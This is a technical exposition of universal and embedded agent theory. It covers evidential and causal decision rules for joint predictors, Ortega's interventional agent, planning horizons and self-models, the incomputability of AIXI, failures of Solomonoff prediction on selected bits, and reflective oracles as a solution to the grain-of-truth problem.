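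The toxoplasmosis result depends on a questionable assumption about the agent's self-knowledge. The correlation between petting and infection comes from people who act on their fondness for cats. An agent that follows the evidential rule will leave the kitten alone whether or not it has the parasite, so its restraint is not evidence of health. A hypothesis on which infected agents pet more often is therefore wrong about this agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's real actions need not follow the probabilities in its model, but they assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter for planning. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice correlates with the prediction whatever rule the agent uses, as long as the predictor can forecast its decisions. The evidential rule is therefore more convincing when the hypotheses describe how this agent decides than when they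 are based on statistics from agents that decide differently.

A problem specific to the causal rule is that the predictor's probabilities do not determine the values it assigns to actions. An action's evidential value depends only on ρ(e|ha), but its causal value also depends on how ρ is divided into universes. Everitt and colleagues show that one can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any action or percept. The causal agent then behaves exactly like the action-evidential one.

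Replacing the two universes in the two-player example with their mixture leaves no weights to shift, so the causal values become 2.46 and 1.72. This matters for a universal agent because ξ_U is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and so is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture. When Everitt and colleagues wrote, there was no general answer to which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the action-evidential rule for their agents for two reasons. First, it allows cooperation that the causal rule excludes, most clearly in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The two players always make the same choice, so with the payoffs above, cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1. Second, the rule suits current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. This second reason is about convenience and does not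 show that an agent should act on conditional probabilities.

### Ortega's interventional agent

Ortega's objection to learning from one's own actions comes from a problem with sequence models that act. Ortega and colleagues considered a model that is trained on recordings of an expert and then chooses actions by sampling from its predictions. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so it predicts the recordings well.

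An agent that does not know where the prize is uses the model to pick a box. The model gives each box probability 0.5, and the agent draws the first. If it then conditions on this action, it becomes certain that the prize is in the first box, because only that arrangement fits. It would have become equally certain about the second box if it had drawn that one. In the recordings, the location of the prize determined which box the expert opened, but it had no influence on the agent's draw, so the correct probability is still 0.5. The model gives this probability if the agent treats its choice as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues call the error of conditioning on the choice *self-delusion*. A chatbot makes the same error if it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers and then continues as if someone who had seen the menu had said so.

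Conditioning on the action is harmless if the agent can see where the prize is, because the action then adds no information about the location. It is nearly harmless if the observations are rich enough to reveal which task the agent faces. The delusion requires a hidden factor that affected both the expert's actions and their results. To correct for it, one must know the direction of causation. If opening a box determined where the prize was, an agent that intervened by opening the first box would be right to expect the prize, even though the model's joint probabilities would be the same.

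Ortega builds this correction into his universal mixture by updating on percepts alone, so the weight of λ after a history is proportional to

w(λ) · Π_k λ(e_k|h_{k−1}a_k),

where h_{k−1} is the history before step k. The action probabilities of λ matter only when the agent acts, since it draws its next action from

Σ_λ w(λ|h) λ(a|h),

using these weights. This amounts to drawing one hypothesis at random according to its weight and doing what the agent in that hypothesis would do. The method is a form of *Thompson sampling*.

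This agent can sample without reinforcing its habits, because the actions it samples don't change the weights. It still has no built-in preference for reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates in the first round with probability 0.5, whatever the payoffs are. If the other player cooperates, it cooperates in the second round with probability 0.82, whichever action it took in the first. Ortega treats rewards as one kind of observation among many, and argues that an agent gets its purposes by continuing patterns in its experience, such as demonstrations and instructions.

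His main theorem is about imitation. The interaction contains a series of slots for actions, and a random draw decides whether the world fills a slot itself, which gives the agent an example, or leaves it for the agent. The target is whatever the world would have written there. If the odds that the agent gets a slot never exceed r, then the total expected divergence between the target and the agent's action distribution, over all the agent's slots, is at most

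r · (−ln w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the program that generates the world's side. When the target is always a definite action, the same bound applies to the expected number of wrong actions. For a world with prior weight 2^(−1000) and a fair draw, r is 1 and the agent makes at most about 693 mistakes on average over an infinite interaction. If the agent gets nine slots in ten, the bound is nine times as large.

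The proof uses evidence from the slots the world fills to draw conclusions about the slots left for the agent, so the two kinds must be alike. The draw that decides who fills a slot may depend on the history the agent has seen but not on the answer the world would have given, and the agent must not be able to tell the result beforehand. For example, if the world showed examples only when they were easy, good predictions on those examples would not guarantee good actions elsewhere. Ortega also says that the theorem is not a claim about reward or safety. The agent can learn to imitate the behavior it sees demonstrated, whether or not that behavior maximizes reward.

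His case against counting actions as evidence is strongest for agents that act by sampling. He considers two programs that make identical predictions about percepts but different predictions about actions. If the agent conditions on an action it has sampled, weight shifts towards the program that gave that action a higher probability, although the agent has learned nothing about how the world responds. This shift changes what a sampling agent does next. If the agent instead picks the action with the highest expected return, assuming it fully controls its later choices, the shift changes its self-model but leaves its percept model and behaviour the same. Such an agent can still suffer from the prize-and-frog delusion, where the hypotheses also disagree about percepts.

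An agent can also keep Ortega's weights and replace the sampling with maximization. The resulting percept model is the mixture that Wyeth and Hutter mention in an aside. They say it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but updates its weights by causal standards.

### Who chooses the later actions?

The value of an action can depend on what the agent does afterwards, as in the two-lever machine. An agent with a joint predictor can either assume that it will choose the best later actions or use its self-model to predict them.

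In *full planning*, the agent assumes that it will choose every later action to be best:

V∗_ρ(h) = max_a Q∗_ρ(h, a)

Q∗_ρ(h, a) = Σ_e ρ(e|ha) [(1−γ) r + γ V∗_ρ(hae)].

It then takes an action with the highest Q∗_ρ(h, a). These are the optimal Bellman equations from before, with the joint predictor's percept model in place of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter define *Joint AIXI* as the agent that does full planning on the percept model of ξ_U. It resembles AIXI except that its actions change the weights of its hypotheses, which makes its rule action-evidential. Wyeth and Hutter call it "somewhat short-sighted" because it does not condition on the later actions it intends to take.

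Meulemans and colleagues define the same kind of agent for any joint predictor. They replace the self-model with a policy π and keep the percept model, which gives

ρ^π(h) = Π_t π(a_t|h_{t−1}) ρ(e_t|h_{t−1}a_t).

An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximizes expected return under ρ^π after every history. The definition requires the grain of uncertainty described earlier. The agent does not use its self-model when planning, so it can be almost certain that it will pull the left lever tomorrow and still choose today's action on the assumption that it will pull the right one.

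In *one-step planning*, the agent chooses only its present action and lets the self-model predict the rest:

V_ρ(h) = Σ_a ρ(a|h) Q_ρ(h, a)

Q_ρ(h, a) = Σ_e ρ(e|ha) [(1−γ) r + γ V_ρ(hae)].

The agent takes an action with the highest Q_ρ(h, a). The first equation averages over the agent's predicted actions, where full planning takes a maximum. The second equation has the same form as in full planning. Self-AIXI plans this way, using separate mixtures for policy and environment.

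Despite its name, a one-step planner takes every later reward into account, discounted as usual, because V_ρ includes them all. At the two-lever machine, an agent that cared only about the next reward would always pull Left. With γ = 0.9, a one-step planner that expects to pull Right on all later steps will pull Right now, as a full planner does, while one that expects to pull Left on all later steps will pull Left. If it expects to pull Right with some fixed probability at each later step, it will pull Right now as long as that probability is above 1/9. A one-step planner is therefore limited by its predictions of its own later actions rather than by how far ahead it looks.

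Between these extremes, Meulemans and colleagues define *k-step planning*, in which the agent assumes control of its next k actions and uses the self-model after that:

Q^k_ρ(h, a) = Σ_e ρ(e|ha) [(1−γ) r + γ max_{a′} Q^{k−1}_ρ(hae, a′)],

with Q^1_ρ equal to the one-step value Q_ρ. Suppose the agent is virtually certain that, once its planned steps are over, it will pull Left for ever. The value of a first pull of Right is then 0.45 with one step of planning, 0.495 with two and about 0.536 with three. Left is worth 0.5 in each case, so the agent needs three steps of planning before it will pull Right. As k grows, the value of Right approaches the full planner's 0.9.

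The self-model can make up for short planning if it learns. In Meulemans and colleagues' informal description, the agent at first plans k steps ahead and relies on a poor self-model for the rest. As the self-model learns to predict the results of this planning, its value estimates come to reflect an agent that plans k steps. Planning k steps on top of those estimates is then like planning 2k steps, and so on. MuZero, a family of game-playing programs from DeepMind, similarly learns a policy by predicting the outcome of its own search. The approach also saves computation, since the value of the agent's expected behaviour is usually much easier to estimate than that of optimal behaviour. The process leads to optimal plans only under further conditions on what the agent believes about itself.

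Full planning does not need a good self-model, but it assumes that the agent will control its actions at every later step. This assumption is reasonable if the agent keeps the same beliefs and decision rule, because it will then make the choice it planned when it reaches a later history. Everitt and colleagues call a mismatch between the planned and actual choices time inconsistency, and they attribute it to the agent wrongly predicting its own actions. The assumption is false if something outside the agent can change what it does. Wyeth therefore prefers one-step planning, which assumes only that the agent controls its present action. His comparison with full planning also shows a disadvantage of the one-step rule, which is that an agent that doubts it will follow through may pass up a plan it would have carried out.

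### When the candidate action changes the self-model

A one-step planner has to settle the question of evidence for its self-model as well as its percept model. For Meulemans and colleagues, a candidate action changes the weights of whole universes, so it changes the agent's forecast of its own later actions too. The one-step value then has a simple form,

Q_ρ(h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ|ha) Q_λ(h, a),

where Q_λ(h, a) is the expected return in universe λ after action a, with the agent's later behaviour supplied by λ. They comment that agents of this kind act as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

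This can reverse a decision even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works. Suppose the agent at the two-lever machine has a credence of 0.9 that it is a Left-puller, which pulls Left with probability 0.99 at each step, and a credence of 0.1 that it is a Right-puller, which pulls Right with probability 0.99. When it considers pulling Right, its credence that it is a Right-puller rises to about 0.92. It therefore expects to keep pulling Right and values Right at about 0.86, compared with 0.50 for Left. If it treated the action as an intervention, its credences would stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Right would then be worth about 0.50 and Left 0.53, so it would pull Left.

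Self-AIXI falls between these two treatments because a candidate action changes its forecast of its own later behaviour but not its beliefs about its environment. Under Ortega's rule, an action changes neither. A fully planning agent does not use a self-model, but it still needs a rule for whether a candidate action should update its percept model.

The terminology is not settled. Everitt and colleagues use "sequential action-evidential decision theory" for a rule with full planning, and Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI in the same terms. Wyeth calls the rule with one-step planning "action evidential decision theory", without "sequential", but in the same essay he also applies the sequential label to his own one-step agent, self-reflective AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues call agents with full planning "embedded Bayes-optimal agents" and the others "k-step planners". A result about an "evidential"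 agent may therefore concern an agent that plans all its later actions or one that only predicts them.

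## Can the predictor learn a history that the agent's own choices produce?

The guarantee that ξ_U predicts well holds only if ξ_U dominates the process that generates the history. When an agent with policy π acts in environment μ, that process is μ^π, so besides a computable environment, the guarantee needs a policy that is computable or at least lower semicomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximizing expected return under ξ_U, which no program can compute. Even on the two-lever machine, which a few lines of code could simulate, joint AIXI's next pull may depend on uncomputable probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the agent's history as the output of a process outside the predictor's hypothesis class, where the usual convergence theorem does not apply.

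### How incomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter place AIXI in the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks problems by how far they are beyond what an ordinary computer can solve. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program prints a series of guesses that converges to it. The guesses may rise or fall, and in general one cannot tell how close the latest guess is. This is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. The next level contains the quantities that are limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that identifies which programs eventually stop.

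| Object | Level |
|---|---|
| ξ_U(h), and every hypothesis in the mixture | Lower semicomputable |
| ξ_U's probability for the next symbol | Limit computable |
| AIXI, if it may fall short of the optimal value by a small ε | Limit computable |
| AIXI, exactly optimal | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

The probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two quantities, each approximated from below, so the approximation of the ratio can rise or fall. Exact optimality is harder because of ties. If one action is better than another, enough computation will show it, but no amount of computation can confirm that two actions are exactly equally good. The last row is an upper limit, and Leike and Hutter do not prove that the exact agent needs that level. The last two rows also assume the Bellman equation for values. Hutter's original definition conditions on the interaction never ending, which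 raises both upper limits by one level. Joint AIXI plans with the next-symbol probabilities of ξ_U, which are limit computable, so the same reasoning gives it the upper limits in the table.

Any lower semicomputable deterministic policy is computable. It gives one action probability 1 and the others 0, so an algorithm can raise its lower bounds on these probabilities until one exceeds 1/2, which identifies the action. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's policy is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. If it were, some computable environment would simulate AIXI, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and give reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI would receive reward 0 forever in this environment and learn to predict this, so the value it expected from following its policy would tend to 0. But the environment predicts every percept correctly,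 so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w, and the expected value of deviating is therefore at least w. AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that hypotheses with a halting oracle can compute the predictions of ξ_U, but the best predictor for this larger class is again too hard for the class to compute. The same happens with any other deterministic oracle. Bringing the predictor within its own class requires a reflective oracle, which sometimes answers at random.

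### Predicting percepts when the actions are arbitrary

A full planner does not need a good self-model, since it uses only the percept model. Unpredictable actions may therefore do no harm, provided that the percepts depend on them in a simple way.

The same question arises for passive prediction. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether Solomonoff induction can learn a computable pattern at some positions of a sequence when the symbols at the other positions follow no pattern. One of their examples is a sequence of images of handwritten characters, each followed by the correct label. A simple rule may determine the label from the image, but the choice of images need not follow a simple rule, or even a computable one. Hutter had posed the problem in 2004, and experts had failed to solve it for six years.

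Wyeth and Hutter apply the results to agents by putting actions at the odd positions and percepts at the even ones. They know of no useful guarantee about joint AIXI's action sequence, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their test case, the *copying environment*, is about as simple as an environment can be. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its only percept is a reward equal to the action it has just taken. A history looks like 00 11 11 00 11, where the second bit of each pair repeats the first. If the action sequence is computable, the whole history is computable and ξ_U learns it quickly. But Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some incomputable action sequences, ξ_U infinitely often gives the true second bit a probability below some fixed threshold less than 1.

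These failures add up. The percept model's probability for the whole series of true percepts is a product with one factor per step,

ρ(e_1|a_1) · ρ(e_2|a_1e_1a_2) · ρ(e_3|a_1e_1a_2e_2a_3) · …

No factor is greater than 1, so if infinitely many are below, say, 0.9, the product tends to zero. After a hundred of those smaller factors, it is already below 0.00003.

AIXI's chronological mixture, ξ_AI, predicts the percepts better on the same actions. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses, with some prior weight w, and gives the true percepts probability 1 whatever the actions are. So ξ_AI gives them probability at least w at every length. If the percept model of ξ_U dominated ξ_AI, it would give them probability at least c·w for some constant c > 0, but its probability falls below every positive number. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the percept model of ξ_U does not dominate ξ_AI.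 They conjecture that ξ_AI does not dominate the percept model of ξ_U either, since treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve prediction, but they have no proof.

The result is consistent with the fact that ξ_U dominates the product mixture, whose percept half is essentially ξ_AI, because that dominance applies to whole histories. If ξ_U gives the percepts an ever smaller probability relative to the product mixture, it must give the actions an ever larger one. This is possible because some programs print an action and then nothing more, which adds to the probability of the action but not to the probability of any percept.

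### How the missing probability causes the failure

The bad action sequence exploits the fact that ξ_U is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Lattimore and colleagues first construct a string z that is fairly probable under ξ_U, although its continuations z0 and z1 are both extremely improbable. They choose a number n, start with z empty, and run the program that approximates ξ_U from below. Whenever the estimate for z0 or z1 exceeds 2^(−n), they append the other bit to z. Each extension rules out a branch with probability greater than 2^(−n), so there can be at most 2^n extensions. After the last one, the estimates for z0 and z1 never exceed 2^(−n).

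The string z is probable because a short program, which needs only n and the procedure, prints it. The program prints each bit as the procedure chooses it, and after the last bit it keeps searching for an extension without ever finding one. A description of n takes about 2·log₂(n) bits, so ξ_U(z) is at least about 1/n². For n = 40, and ignoring constant factors, z has a probability of about 1 in 1,600, while z0 and z1 have a combined probability of at most 1 in 550 billion. Nearly all the probability of z therefore comes from programs that print nothing after z.

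Lattimore and colleagues then join such strings into one infinite sequence, making each extreme enough to outweigh the effect of everything before it. Along this sequence, the sum of the probabilities of the two possible next bits repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero.

Writing every bit twice turns this sequence into a history of the copying environment. Any program for the single sequence can be converted into one for the doubled sequence that holds back the second copy of each bit until the next bit is ready. If the original program stops producing output after its hundredth bit, the converted one stops after the hundredth action and before the percept that copies it, so the leak occurs where the percept should be. The conversion reduces the program's weight by a constant factor, so the missing share no longer has to approach 1, but it still exceeds some fixed positive fraction infinitely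 often.

The failure is mild for prediction but worse for an agent that computes expected returns. The missing probability stands for the sequence ending, and none of it goes to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues note that the true bit's probability stays above a positive constant, and someone who always bet on the more probable bit would eventually stop making mistakes. The agent's Bellman equation, however, sums over percepts, so missing probability contributes no reward. If a quarter of the probability is missing after an action that certainly pays 1, the agent expects only 0.75 from that step. This could change its decision if more probability is missing after the better action than after the worse one.

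The failure also depends on how one defines ξ_U. Lattimore and colleagues prove that it occurs for the sum over programs, with any universal machine. The mixture form agrees with that sum up to a constant factor, but a constant factor can determine whether a probability converges to 1 or stays at 0.9. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, expect the failure to occur for some but not all of the lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate all the others.

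### What normalization repairs

Since the trouble comes from missing probability, one can try Solomonoff normalization, which rescales the probabilities that remain. This makes no difference to most results about Solomonoff induction, but it does here. Lattimore and colleagues consider a computable rule that looks at the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on some infinite sequence and is never wrong, then the normalized ξ_U gives the predicted bits a probability that tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

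The proof compares the programs that print a wrong bit with those that print the right one. Because the rule is computable, one can monitor a program's output and cut it off at its first mistake. Each erring program then becomes one that prints a finite string and stops. Programs that stop are at a disadvantage because they must specify where to stop. For example, a program that prints exactly a million 1s has to encode the number one million, whereas a program that prints 1s for ever does not. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved that, along any infinite sequence, the weight of the stopping programs becomes negligible compared with ξ_U. The probability of a mistake therefore tends to zero relative to the probability of the correct bit.

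That theorem was an unpublished communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof of it. They prove the convergence differently, using a game in which two players distribute probability over the branches of a tree. Their proof also gives convergence rates, which are much worse than for sequences that are computable throughout. If a program of k bits generates a whole sequence, the total error of ξ_U is at most about 0.69k plus a constant, or roughly 14 for a 20-bit program. If a program of k bits describes only a pattern among arbitrary bits, their limit on the total *squared* error is proportional to k⁴·2^(2k), or about 10^17 for 20 bits. They do not know whether the true figure has to grow exponentially. The unsquared total has no fixed limit. Even for a rule that always answers 0, some inputs make it grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the number of inputs.

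Simple rules for labelling inputs have a better bound on the squared error, a polynomial in k, if their running time is limited. This case includes environments like the copying one, where a one-bit percept depends only on the latest action.

By comparison, the total error of ξ_AI in any deterministic environment is at most ln(1/w), where w is the environment's prior weight, whatever actions the agent takes. This is because ξ_AI gives the true percepts a probability of at least w. If w is 2^(−20), the bound is about 14. Wyeth and Hutter see the difficulty of proving anything similar for joint AIXI as justifying Hutter's decision to define a separate mixture for environments.

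Normalization is nevertheless enough for a general result about agents. Wyeth and Hutter show that in any deterministic computable environment, the normalized joint predictor's probability for the true next percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. The actions may be incomputable or adversarial, so the theorem covers the ones joint AIXI would choose. The environment may also fail to respond after actions the agent never takes, because Lattimore and colleagues extended their result to rules that are defined only along the sequence that actually occurs. Normalization does not make prediction harder to compute, because the probabilities of the next symbol are limit computable with or without it.

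The theorem is limited to the path the agent follows, so an agent that always pulls Left may still misjudge Right for ever.

### Stochastic environments and joint AIXI's own actions

Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Nobody has proved that the normalized joint predictor learns this probability under arbitrary actions. Lattimore and colleagues left the stochastic case open and thought it would need a different approach. Their proof cuts programs off at their first mistake, but in a stochastic environment no single reward counts as a mistake. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to hold in the stochastic case.

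One natural strategy is to compare ξ_U with a hybrid hypothesis that predicts percepts with the true environment and actions with ξ_U's own forecasts, but the mixture may not contain this hybrid. ξ_U's forecasts are only limit computable, so the hybrid need not be lower semicomputable. If ξ_U did dominate the hybrid, it could lose only a constant number of bits to the true environment on the percepts alone, because the action factors of ξ_U and the hybrid are identical on any history and would cancel.

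Kusum carries out this strategy for the predictor based on a reflective oracle, where hypotheses can compute the predictor's own forecasts. That predictor learns deterministic and stochastic rules, and its expected total squared error has an upper bound proportional to the length of the rule's description. Kusum states that this does not settle the question for the ordinary predictor.

It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful action sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that such sequences exist, but not that a reward-seeking agent would choose one. In the copying environment, an agent that settles on action 1 earns the maximum reward and produces a computable history, which even the unnormalized ξ_U learns. To follow a harmful sequence, the agent would have to take action 0 infinitely often and earn nothing each time. The agent's policy is incomputable as a rule for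 all possible histories, but the one history it produces may still be simple. But nobody has shown that joint AIXI avoids harmful sequences in the copying environment or any other, so how well it learns in reasonable environments remains open.

### Reweighting hypotheses by percepts alone

The mixture of percept halves that Wyeth and Hutter mention in an aside, which updates its weights on percepts alone, avoids the problem of adversarial actions altogether:

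ξ_per(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_λ w(λ) · Π_k λ(e_k|h_{k−1}a_k).

In ξ_U, but not in ξ_per, a hypothesis that predicts percepts perfectly can lose weight because it predicts actions badly, and a program that is about to stop producing output can gain weight by predicting actions well.

This mixture dominates ξ_AI. If a fair coin chooses each action and the percepts follow ξ_AI, the resulting distribution over histories is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses λ, and its percept half is ξ_AI. The mixture therefore assigns the true percepts in the copying environment a probability above a fixed positive number, whatever the actions are. If the mixture dominates a computable environment μ, even a stochastic one, with constant c, then its expected total loss compared with μ is at most log₂(1/c) bits, whether the actions come from a coin, an adversary or an incomputable planner. AIXI's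 mixture has the same kind of guarantee but, unlike ξ_per, need not include the percept half of ξ_U.

In exchange, the agent no longer learns about the world directly from its own actions. With the full list of hypotheses, it could still discover that another player's choices tend to match its own, because the percept half of ξ_U treats actions as evidence and would gain weight if it predicted better. But the agent would first have to see the match in its percepts, whereas with ξ_U, a single action can be enough to infer it.

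The mixture also gives no probabilities for actions, so a one-step planner would need a separate self-model. The percept halves may not be lower semicomputable, so the mixture, unlike ξ_U and ξ_AI, may be impossible to approximate from below.

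## How can an agent's own policy be among the hypotheses it considers?

Joint AIXI has no general guarantee of learning, because none of its hypotheses need describe a world in which joint AIXI chooses the actions. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer met a similar problem in 1993, when they studied players who learn about each other in an endlessly repeated game. Such players learn to predict one another if each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, which means that they give positive probability to what the others really do. For a joint predictor ρ, the condition is that the mixture gives positive weight to the process that generates the history, the agent's own policy included:

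w(μ^π) > 0.

This condition is circular because the agent derives its policy π from ρ, which is an average over a list of universes that has to include μ^π. Suppose we draw up a list, work out the agent's policy and find that μ^π is missing. Adding it changes ρ, so the agent may follow a different policy, whose universe may also be missing.

Some short lists of hypotheses include the agent's own policy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes two players in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each considers only policies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these policies, its best reply is also on the list. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on the list.

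A universal agent needs a much longer list of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues require the list to contain every computable universe and every universe in which a computable environment interacts with agents that plan with a universal mixture over this same list. They also want the list to extend beyond computable universes only as far as this requires.

### What a reflective oracle answers

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) approaches the problem through the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's source code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes. The players also couldn't both correctly predict a definite choice by the other, because the one who was going to lose would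 switch.

Their solution replaces simulation with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that any machine in the theory may query. A query consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The machine T may flip coins and may itself query the oracle. If T always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

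- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability equals p, the answer may be random.

A machine can query the oracle about itself. The query needs only a description of the machine, which a program can obtain by Kleene's recursion theorem. The machine does not have to run itself to make the query, so it avoids an infinite loop.

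But self-reference also allows a version of the liar paradox. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, T always outputs 0, and if it always answers 0, T always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong in both cases. If the oracle instead answers 1 with probability y, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − y, and the only consistent value is y = 1/2. T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the third rule permits a random answer.

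The oracle's coin need not be fair. Suppose a machine asks the same question about itself, and outputs 1 with probability 0.3 if the answer is 1 and 0.9 if the answer is 0. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is

0.3y + 0.9(1 − y) = 0.9 − 0.6y.

Neither y = 0 nor y = 1 is consistent, so this probability must equal 1/2, which gives y = 2/3. But if a machine repeats the answer it receives, then y = 0, y = 1/2 and y = 1 are all consistent, so there is more than one reflective oracle.

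Any single query of this kind has a consistent answer. To see why, let f(y) be the machine's probability of outputting 1 when the oracle answers 1 with probability y. If f(0) ≤ p, the oracle can always answer 0. If f(1) ≥ p, it can always answer 1. Otherwise, f(0) > p > f(1). If the machine makes a limited number of queries, f is continuous, so f(y) = p for some y between 0 and 1, and the oracle is allowed to answer 1 with that probability. The argument still holds if the machine asks the same question a hundred times and contradicts the majority answer, because its output probability still varies continuously with y.

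The full theorem requires consistent answers to infinitely many interdependent queries at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove it with a fixed-point argument. They also give a more elementary proof for suitable finite sets of queries. It treats the queries as players in a game and relies on the existence of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

### Machines that never halt, and how hard the oracle is to compute

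A machine may also run for ever with some probability, in which case its probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 sum to less than one. The oracle then answers as if the machine output 1 with some probability q, where q is at least the machine's probability of outputting 1 and 1 − q is at least its probability of outputting 0. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs for ever, q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

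A binary search recovers q by asking the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow q down to an interval of length 1/1024. Every machine therefore has a *completion*, a proper probability distribution that any other machine can compute to any chosen accuracy by querying the oracle. Its probabilities sum to 1, whereas those of the hypotheses in ξ_U can sum to less.

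The oracle answers questions about machines that may not halt, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that no machine can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

At each stage, the program that approximates this oracle adds one query to its list, refines the answer probabilities it has already chosen, and runs the listed machines for a few more steps to look for contradictions. It backtracks when every way of continuing leads to a contradiction. Each stage has finitely many options, and at least one endless path exists because a reflective oracle exists. The program therefore revises each early choice only finitely often, although nobody can tell which revision is the last.

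### Putting the predictor and the policy on the list

The list of universes now consists of the completions of all machines with access to one reflective oracle. The predictor has to be on the list too, since otherwise the agent's policy could not use it and still be on the list. The natural candidate is the weighted sum

M(h) = Σ_λ w(λ) λ(h).

With Solomonoff-style weights, one can only approximate M from below. The probability of the next symbol b after a history h is the ratio M(hb)/M(h), so estimates of it may rise or fall. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for mixtures over policies, and Meulemans and colleagues adapt the solution to mixtures over whole universes.

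The trick is to let the predictor refer to itself. Let R be a machine that has its own description, and let ρ be its completion. After history h, R outputs the next symbol b with probability M(hb)/ρ(h). It can find the denominator to any accuracy by querying the oracle about its own predictions on shorter histories. The oracle then assigns any probability that R leaves over, so

ρ(b|h) ≥ M(hb)/ρ(h), and therefore ρ(hb) ≥ M(hb).

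Since M is at least w(λ)λ for each universe λ, ρ dominates every universe on the list, and it is on the list itself.

The agent's policy comes next. Given ρ, the agent can estimate the value of each action as closely as it likes, but estimates alone never reveal an exact tie. Fallenstein and colleagues found that a single query can make the choice. For two actions, Left and Right, let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

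[Q_ρ(h, Right) − Q_ρ(h, Left) + 1] / 2.

Values lie between 0 and 1, so this is a valid probability. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2 and pulls Right if the answer is 1. At the two-lever machine, for example, an agent that expects to pull Right from then on values Right at 0.9 and Left at 0.86. E outputs 1 with probability 0.52, so the agent pulls Right. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal. With more actions, the agent compares each new one with the best so far.

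This procedure always halts, so the policy is itself a machine with access to the oracle. The method works for both full and one-step planning. Wyeth calls the resulting one-step planner self-reflective AIXI.

An exactly optimal policy for ordinary AIXI is known to be limit computable only with a halting oracle. With a reflective oracle, the policy's action probabilities are the oracle's answer probabilities, so they are limit computable if the reflective oracle is.

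### Convergence along the actual history

If the environment μ is computable, or computable with the oracle, one machine can alternate between running the agent's policy and running the environment. The process μ^π is then on the list, so ρ dominates it, and the usual limit on the predictor's total expected loss applies. By the chain rule, the loss splits into one term for each action and one for each percept. If D(P, Q) is the expected number of bits that forecast Q loses compared with P when P generates the outcome, then

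Σ_t E[ D(π(·|h), ρ(·|h)) + D(μ(·|ha), ρ(·|ha)) ] ≤ log₂(1/w(μ^π)),

where each term uses the history at time t and the expectation is over histories from μ^π. No term is negative, so the action terms and the percept terms both have finite sums, and the expected loss of the self-model and of the percept model must tend to zero.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging also applies, even in random environments, such as one with a lever that pays out with probability 0.7. Merging occurs only along the actual history, so it does not ensure that the agent chooses the best action.

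The bound is useful only if μ^π has enough weight. Kusum shows how small this weight can be for hypotheses that calculate their probabilities from the predictor's own forecasts. If a k-bit program turns the forecasts into the hypothesis, then on any sequence the predictor's total log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most k + C bits, where C is the same for all such hypotheses. An agent that follows a short planning rule in a simple environment fits this description if its action probabilities vary continuously with the forecasts. An exact maximizer jumps from one action to another at a tie, so its program has to query the oracle directly, but the program can still be short.

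### From single decisions to Self-AIXI

Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle was for agents that decide once. If two such agents play matching pennies, the oracle must make each choose heads half the time, because any other probability would give one of them a definite best reply. More generally, agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

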